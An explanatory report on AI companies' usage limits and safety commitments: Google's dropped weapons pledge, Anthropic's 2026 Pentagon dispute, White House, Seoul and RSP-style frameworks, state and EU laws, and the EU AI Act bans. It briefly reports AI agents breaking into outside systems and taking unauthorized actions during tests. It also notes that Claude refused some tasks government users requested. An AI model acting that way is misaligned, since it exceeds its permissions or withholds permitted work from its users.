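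Amnesty International called Google's 2025 decision "shameful". In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the American privacy group EPIC accused the company of breaking a promise. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military technology, told Computer Weekly that Google evidently felt able to make the change without significant backlash. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 7 percent the day after the decision, but Alphabet had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion on equipment that year, which are much likelier explanations.

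The four employees who left in 2026 were Turner, the Android security director René Mayrhofer, and the DeepMind researchers Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch. They objected to military contracts or to Google's lack of control over them, more than a year after Google dropped the pledge. Maven shows that staff will resign over such work even if the company never promised to avoid it. In the decision rule, such resignations therefore reduce *g*, the gain from the forbidden use. Only the extra anger at a broken promise counts toward *c*, the penalty for abandoning the rule. For Google in 2025, *c* seems to have been a few days of bad press.

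The pledge stood for more than six and a half years, and Google is not known to have built a weapon in that time, which is the best argument that the pledge bound the company. Google cited it when giving up JEDI, and employees used it to argue against Nimbus. Nolan reports that the Maven affair made the company wary of any defence project, although the protest may have caused that more than the pledge did.

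Sceptics can answer that Google never gave up a contract it was likely to win, and that it deleted the promise five months before its first large Pentagon award for advanced AI. The award was small for a company of its size, since even $200 million in a single year would have been about 0.06 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. A place in the growing defence market was worth more. By 2026, refusing the Pentagon also carried risks, because it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for doing so.

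The sceptics have the better case, though the pledge probably had a small effect. In 2018 angry engineers made weapons work unattractive to Google, and the pledge reflected that. By 2025 the engineers had less power. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Military demand for AI had also grown, and a promise that was so easy to delete could not offset these changes. The drone contest suggests that Google still has reasons to avoid some weapons work, even without a public promise.

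## Anthropic's contract terms and the Pentagon, 2026

Unlike Google's pledge, Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company remove two of them. Anthropic did not want to sell either forbidden use, and the Pentagon said it did not want to buy them. The dispute still ended with the government excluding Anthropic from military supply.

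### The two limits

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and kill people without a human making the decision. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had contained both limits throughout, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it gave the company one of its four AI awards of July 2025.

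In other respects the Pentagon's terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The two remaining limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and could not enforce them technically.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's system for its own staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

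Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the military had "no interest" in either use. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* likewise reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for them. If that was true and would stay true, neither limit constrained the Pentagon, and it could have kept both without giving anything up.

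### From the ultimatum to the appeal

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply-chain risk, under two separate statutes |
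| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, issues an injunction against the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declines to suspend the finding under the other statute |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
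| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would push it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

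Negotiations continued after the formal finding. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

The injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before the penalties but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Lin (2026) stated that it "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products or services", using the administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic never asked the courts to make the Pentagon buy Claude on the company's terms.

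The exclusion upheld in September was still in place in late November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing that month. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

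### What the two courts made of the terms

The two courts applied different laws. The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. She held that it was aimed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on a contract term. The 2018 statute before the D.C. Circuit is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

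The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The limits had been in place for two years, and officials recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on AI regulation.

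There is evidence for both accounts. In his ultimatum, Hegseth tied the penalty to the term and mentioned no other way to avoid it, which supports the majority. But a buyer that merely disliked a term would normally go to another seller. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that. Anthropic's refusal of the term probably started the conflict, and its public criticism probably made the punishment harsher.

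Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

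### Why refuse a ban on something one does not intend?

The simplest suspicion is that the Pentagon wanted the forbidden uses, or thought it might. Lin's account of the record describes no planned operation that either limit would have stopped. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, because such plans would be classified and the government's only written case for the finding was Michael's four-page memorandum. But the Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years, and it demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier, which looks more like a general policy than an attempt to hide one secret project.

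A party can also be honest that it has no plans for a use and still refuse to ban it, because its plans may change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Pentagon saw a 5 percent chance of wanting a lawful use that the terms forbade during the contract, and that this use would be worth $1 billion. Signing would then cost an expected $50 million, even if "no interest" truthfully described its current plans. The cost would be lower if another company could supply the same thing, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

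The phrase "any lawful use" also permitted some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select their own targets. American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

Unclear wording is a more innocent explanation. Officials could reasonably worry about whether sifting through foreign communications that include Americans counts as mass surveillance, or whether a missile-defence system that fires by itself counts as autonomous warfare. The two sides traded drafts for three months, and Michael's "very close" email suggests that they could have settled much of this with clearer wording.

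Anthropic's own proposal for hard cases may have made matters worse. According to Michael, its leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. That would be of little use to an officer facing an incoming attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, but Michael's complaint about an "approval role" had at least some basis if he described the meeting accurately. Unclear wording is a reason to define a term or list its exceptions, but Hegseth's ultimatum instead demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses".

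Officials mostly argued on principle that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon, and he used the word "veto" again when he announced the penalties. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority agreed that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

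The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But the government also decides when it signs a contract term. It had accepted these two terms for years and could have bought a different model. "Veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. The company could not see or block a forbidden use, so at most it could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

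Michael's memorandum relied heavily on a different fear, that Claude would stop working in the middle of an operation. In its account of the appeal ruling, Bot Mutiny cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael wrote that an executive's questions had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and before the penalties Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its technology in the capture.

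During the California case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut down a model in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Michael warned of interference during operations in a declaration of 17 March but dropped the claim from his next one, a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might train its preferences into a future version.

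The D.C. Circuit majority took that worry seriously, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. In one known case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model instead of the version made for government. The judges also pointed out that the Pentagon cannot avoid future versions by using an old model for ever. At the hearing in May, two of them had suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason for caution, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

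A model's refusals are a real problem for a military user, but they do not explain the dispute over these two terms. Removing the terms from a contract does not retrain Claude, and a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" can still deliver a model that refuses some requests. The government also conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's opaque model. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed from other companies because officials no longer trusted it, and they attributed that distrust largely to the dispute over the terms.

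The principle about suppliers therefore fits the record best, probably together with a wish to keep options open. Google's April 2026 contract also supports this explanation, because in it the Pentagon accepted an apparently unenforceable statement about the same two uses.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The clauses it published allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from directing autonomous weapons by themselves where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and required any handling of Americans' private information to follow existing surveillance law.

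The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon prohibited little or nothing that the government's own rules allowed. Such a clause can still be useful because a breach gives the supplier grounds to end the contract. OpenAI also said that the text referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not expand what the Pentagon could do with OpenAI's models. If a court agreed with that reading, the clause would begin to constrain the Pentagon once the government relaxed its rules.

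After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it and the Pentagon had added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from commercial brokers. The ban went further than existing law, because agencies can often buy such data legally. The word "intentionally" left out Americans whose information turns up in a search aimed at someone else. The weapons clause still depended on what law and policy require, so it remained weaker than Anthropic's.

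OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the deal. Amodei led a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, but it is fair to ask how OpenAI would detect a forbidden use in classified work.

Within days of punishing Anthropic, Pentagon officials agreed to an amendment limiting surveillance with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Most explanations of the Pentagon's behaviour do not easily account for this. If officials had been secretly planning mass surveillance of Americans with commercial AI, they would have had reason to refuse OpenAI's limit too, unless they expected to get around the wording. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with a strict rule that suppliers may set no limits. It suggests that officials could tolerate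 a narrow limit from a company that had first accepted "all lawful purposes" and had not publicly challenged them.

### The price of keeping a slack ban

In the decision rule, *c* is a loss from abandoning a rule, but Hegseth penalised Anthropic for keeping one. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if all of them took effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

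Anthropic's refusal is therefore much better evidence of commitment than Google's pledge was, because Anthropic kept its terms even though, under Hegseth's ultimatum, dropping them would have spared it the penalties. How much the refusal hurt Anthropic is uncertain, because the injunction limited the damage and the government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Amodei may also have expected the refusal to please employees and customers.

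The terms did much less to constrain the Pentagon. A limit in one supplier's contract stops a customer only if the customer cannot get the same thing elsewhere, and by the end of April both OpenAI and Google had agreed to all lawful uses. If the Pentagon comes to want an autonomous weapon run by a language model, Anthropic's refusal will delay it only until another company's model can do the job. The label also discourages other suppliers from insisting on similar terms, as Henderson feared. MeriTalk reported in April that the finding blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, so a company that depends on military customers now has a reason to avoid such a dispute.

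### Bills to write the limits into law

A statute could impose both limits without giving any company a say in military decisions. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which the government has already promised to leave to humans. When Google signed its contract at the end of April, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI.

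The bill would help test the Pentagon's stated reasons. If officials objected only to a supplier setting the rules, they should have little objection to Congress setting the same rules, provided the definitions were workable. If they opposed even a carefully drafted statute, that would suggest they wanted to keep the option of using AI in these ways. The statute would also cover OpenAI, Google and any later supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors.

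## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight safety promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Unlike the limits that Anthropic wrote into its Pentagon contract, almost all of these promises commit companies to do something, such as test a model before release. Like a ban on a use that no firm plans, such a promise does not constrain a company that would have done the thing anyway.

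### The eight White House commitments

| Commitment | Practice in July 2023 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with outsiders | OpenAI and Anthropic already did this | Covering a full list of dangers, including a model copying itself |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | Little formal sharing | A standing forum for it |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Companies already guarded them as trade secrets | Programmes to catch thieves on the staff |
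| Reward outsiders who report flaws | OpenAI had a scheme that left out flaws in its models | Rewards that cover AI systems |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Adobe and others had a labelling standard | Marking by the main developers |
| Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests | Common for large releases | Doing so for every major new model |
| Research risks to society | Most had teams for this | Nothing specific |
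| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Companies already advertised such work | Nothing specific |

The most demanding promises were to secure model weights and to share information with governments. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company could hardly fail to keep the last two promises.

The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

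A year later, companies had neglected the new parts of the commitments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. OpenAI's reward scheme still excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, which the commitments explicitly mention. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the wording was so vague that a weak scheme arguably complied.

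### Scoring the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on the promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, counting only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

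OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple bottom with 13 percent. The average was about 53 percent. Security of model weights averaged only 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. (The published paper also prints 22.9 percent for this commitment, but the company scores it reports cannot produce that figure.)

A company that scored zero may still have acted, since a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft of its model weights. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

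High scores can mislead too. The promise to mark AI-made audio and images scored highest, at 92 percent, but it didn't constrain half the signatories, which made no models that produce audio or images and received full marks automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

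The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so its scores, like any compliance rate, can't show that the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish reports showing whether they changed their behaviour.

The scores are also consistent with a selection effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. However, there is some evidence that the commitments influenced companies on one of the new items. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to join or create an industry forum for sharing information on risks, and they founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month.

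### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that come closer to a ban. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk from a model it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Anthropic had introduced the idea in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

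A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model is near the threshold. Dario Amodei said that "our commitments have held up pretty well" in an interview (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*) when Anthropic's models were still at the lower level and the promise had not yet been seriously tested.

One of the people who devised these policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says they were never meant to be unbreakable. A company that has published a threshold will work harder on safeguards because it would be embarrassing to reach the threshold without them, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On this account, whether the company would really stop at the threshold matters less than whether the promise makes it prepare beforehand.

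Companies have since said that several models reached a threshold, or that they could not rule it out.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Released it with the next level of safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treated as "high" risk in biology | Released it with added safeguards |
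| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning level for the same kinds of weapons | Released it with added safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity | Released it with added safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Could not rule out "critical" risk in cybersecurity | Slowed the release |

The first four cases are decent evidence that the frameworks had an effect. The companies acted before they were certain a model was dangerous, and the safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, annoy some legitimate customers. But the companies might have added similar filters anyway to avoid a scandal, and no company had to give up a model.

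Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's framework, which since April 2025 had required the company to halt further development of a model at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release, paused some model work and said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI had released Astra by October. It could argue that a model has not reached a level just because the company can't rule that out, but in 2025 it had applied the "high" safeguards to ChatGPT agent on similar evidence. The framework led to some delay, and OpenAI began to revise it just as its strictest clause became relevant.

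### Which promises companies rewrote

OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. The new version allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly announced the change and judged that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that its new security level no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a critique that lists this among several quiet weakenings, along with the removal of promises to plan for pauses and to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Given the timing, Anthropic seems to have narrowed the insider requirement to what it could meet, though that may have been more honest than keeping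 a broader promise it couldn't fulfil.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. In an interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and relies more on published risk reports, some with outside review.

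Kaplan's argument fits a game-theory model in which a developer that holds back alone does worst, but Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Stopping was a distant possibility then, and it had become expensive by the time Anthropic withdrew the promise.

Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic on the same day. That week, Anthropic abandoned a pledge that would have stopped its main business and accepted heavy penalties for keeping two contract terms that ruled out uses it did not want to sell.

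### Pauses that no rule required

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in summer 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

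These pauses resulted more from the incidents and from staff than from written thresholds. More than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

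On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay does not seem to have followed from any earlier written commitment. The announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that Anthropic "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training the next generation. It mentions no threshold or clause that compelled the delay and says that no incident prompted it.

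The order of events supports this reading. In a roadmap published on 19 October, Anthropic planned to write a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)). It began the delay before that date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

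The delay may have hurt Anthropic little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One reader of the announcement asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but Anthropic did at least publicly choose a delay after dropping its promise to pause.

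### How a company policy became a legal duty

GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The clearest example is the duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic published one voluntarily in 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to do the same. California then made publication compulsory with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

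SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it secures unreleased model weights. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment.

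The law also lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, so a broken promise that once risked bad press can now lead to a lawsuit. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

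California's SB 53 does not set the thresholds or require a company to stop when it reaches one. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. How hard it is to drop a commitment therefore matters more than the fine, and SB 53 makes dropping one only slightly harder.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents that the law requires. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic (2026) still calls it "a voluntary framework" on the policy's web page, updated on 2 December 2026. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause by changing this policy, which the law did not require.

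The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban, the only duty that could have stopped a release, and kept the duties that resembled what companies already did. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

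The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has stricter written terms. Signatories agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to continue developing or selling a model only if it stays within that level. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show compliance with duties in the EU AI Act that also bind non-signatories. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is therefore the closest of the three to a legally binding promise to stop, although companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can question.

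### The voluntary American review of 2026

While states were making company practices mandatory, the US government set up another voluntary scheme. In August 2026 the Trump administration briefed AI companies on a process for reviewing new models before release, which an executive order of 2 June had called for. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* reports that the process covers only American developers of proprietary models, whose weights are not public. The rules are classified, and there is no clear means of enforcing them.

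Secrecy makes this scheme weaker than the White House commitments in one respect. Wang and colleagues could compare the 2023 promises with what companies disclosed. Under this scheme, outsiders don't know what a company has agreed to, so a company that departs from the process risks little public embarrassment. The government may have good reasons to hide how it tests models for hacking ability, but it could publish which companies took part and whether they waited for the results.

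On 29 September, six companies signed a further voluntary accord at the White House providing for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

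Another voluntary practice may become law in the same way. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. By November Anthropic had started working with them, and Amodei wanted Congress to require the same of every frontier developer. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or release when the risk was unacceptable, a power that neither California nor New York has adopted.

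Amodei says a federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have displaced a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) judged that this made the bill not clearly better than passing nothing.

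## The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally banned eight practices, from social scoring to live facial recognition by police in public places. Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a ninth took effect in December 2026. The fine for a company that breaches any of them, the largest in the Act, is up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most of the cost to business comes from the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Their makers must manage risks, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible.

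### Which practices already existed

| Banned practice | Known use in the EU before the ban | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | Manipulative design was common, but nobody advertised AI for subliminal influence | Must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | No known product built for this | Same harm test |
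| Social scoring | No company scored people's conduct in general; some public agencies scored benefit claimants | Treatment must be disproportionate or based on unrelated data |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | A few police schemes | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Clearview AI, which some police officers had tried | Only untargeted scraping, and only of faces |
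| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Call-centre and job-interview software | Medical and safety uses allowed |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Few known products | Labelling of lawfully acquired data allowed |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Police trials, including one at a Berlin station | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and serious threats |

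The ban on social scoring comes closest to constraining nothing, at least for companies. European politicians had China's social credit schemes in mind, and the 2021 draft covered only public authorities. The final law also covers companies, although none was selling a general score of Europeans' conduct. Companies do score people for narrower purposes such as lending, and the ban still allows most of that. A bank may reduce a customer's credit because she missed loan payments, but it would risk breaking the law if it did so because of whom she follows on social media.

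Public bodies had more to give up. The Dutch tax office had used a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against parents claiming childcare benefit, and the wider scandal over false fraud accusations led the government to resign in 2021. The ban also covers software that an agency builds for itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which give the example of an authority that predicts fraud among people who receive a household allowance.

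Clearview AI, an American company, had already built a business on face scraping. It had copied billions of photographs from the web and sold police a tool for matching faces against them. Officers in Sweden and Finland, among other countries, had tried the tool. The practice was already illegal in Europe, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the new ban as consistent with earlier cases under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined Clearview about €90 million in total, which it is not known to have paid.

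Clearview says it does no business in the EU. The AI Act applies to a foreign supplier only if it offers its system in the EU or someone uses the output there, so the ban may not apply to the best-known company of this kind. The ban was never slack, because *g* was plainly positive for Clearview, but a fine that a company can ignore from abroad adds little to *c*.

Companies also sold emotion recognition for use at work. Some call-centre software rates how angry or bored a voice sounds, and some recruiters have used software to analyse candidates' faces in video interviews. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank roughly €650,000 for using software that guessed people's emotions on customer-service calls. European police also wanted live facial recognition. German federal police tested it in Berlin in 2017 and 2018, and the city of Nice tried it on volunteers at its 2019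 carnival.

### How the wording moves the line

The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but national authorities will probably follow them, at least at first. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. Some of the article's wording makes its bans broader than they look. The ban on manipulation, for example, applies whether distorting people's behaviour was the system's objective or only its effect. So a company can't defend itself by pleading good intentions, though it could under a Texas statute that borrows from this list.

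The same ban also requires significant harm, which excludes most of the tricks online shops use to keep people buying. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gives the qualifying example of a service designed to push users into substantial financial commitments through hidden pressure.

The ban on crime prediction covers only the use of AI to judge a person's risk of offending "solely" from a profile. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. Under the guidelines, the ban also does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. The Dutch police introduced a national system of that type in 2017.

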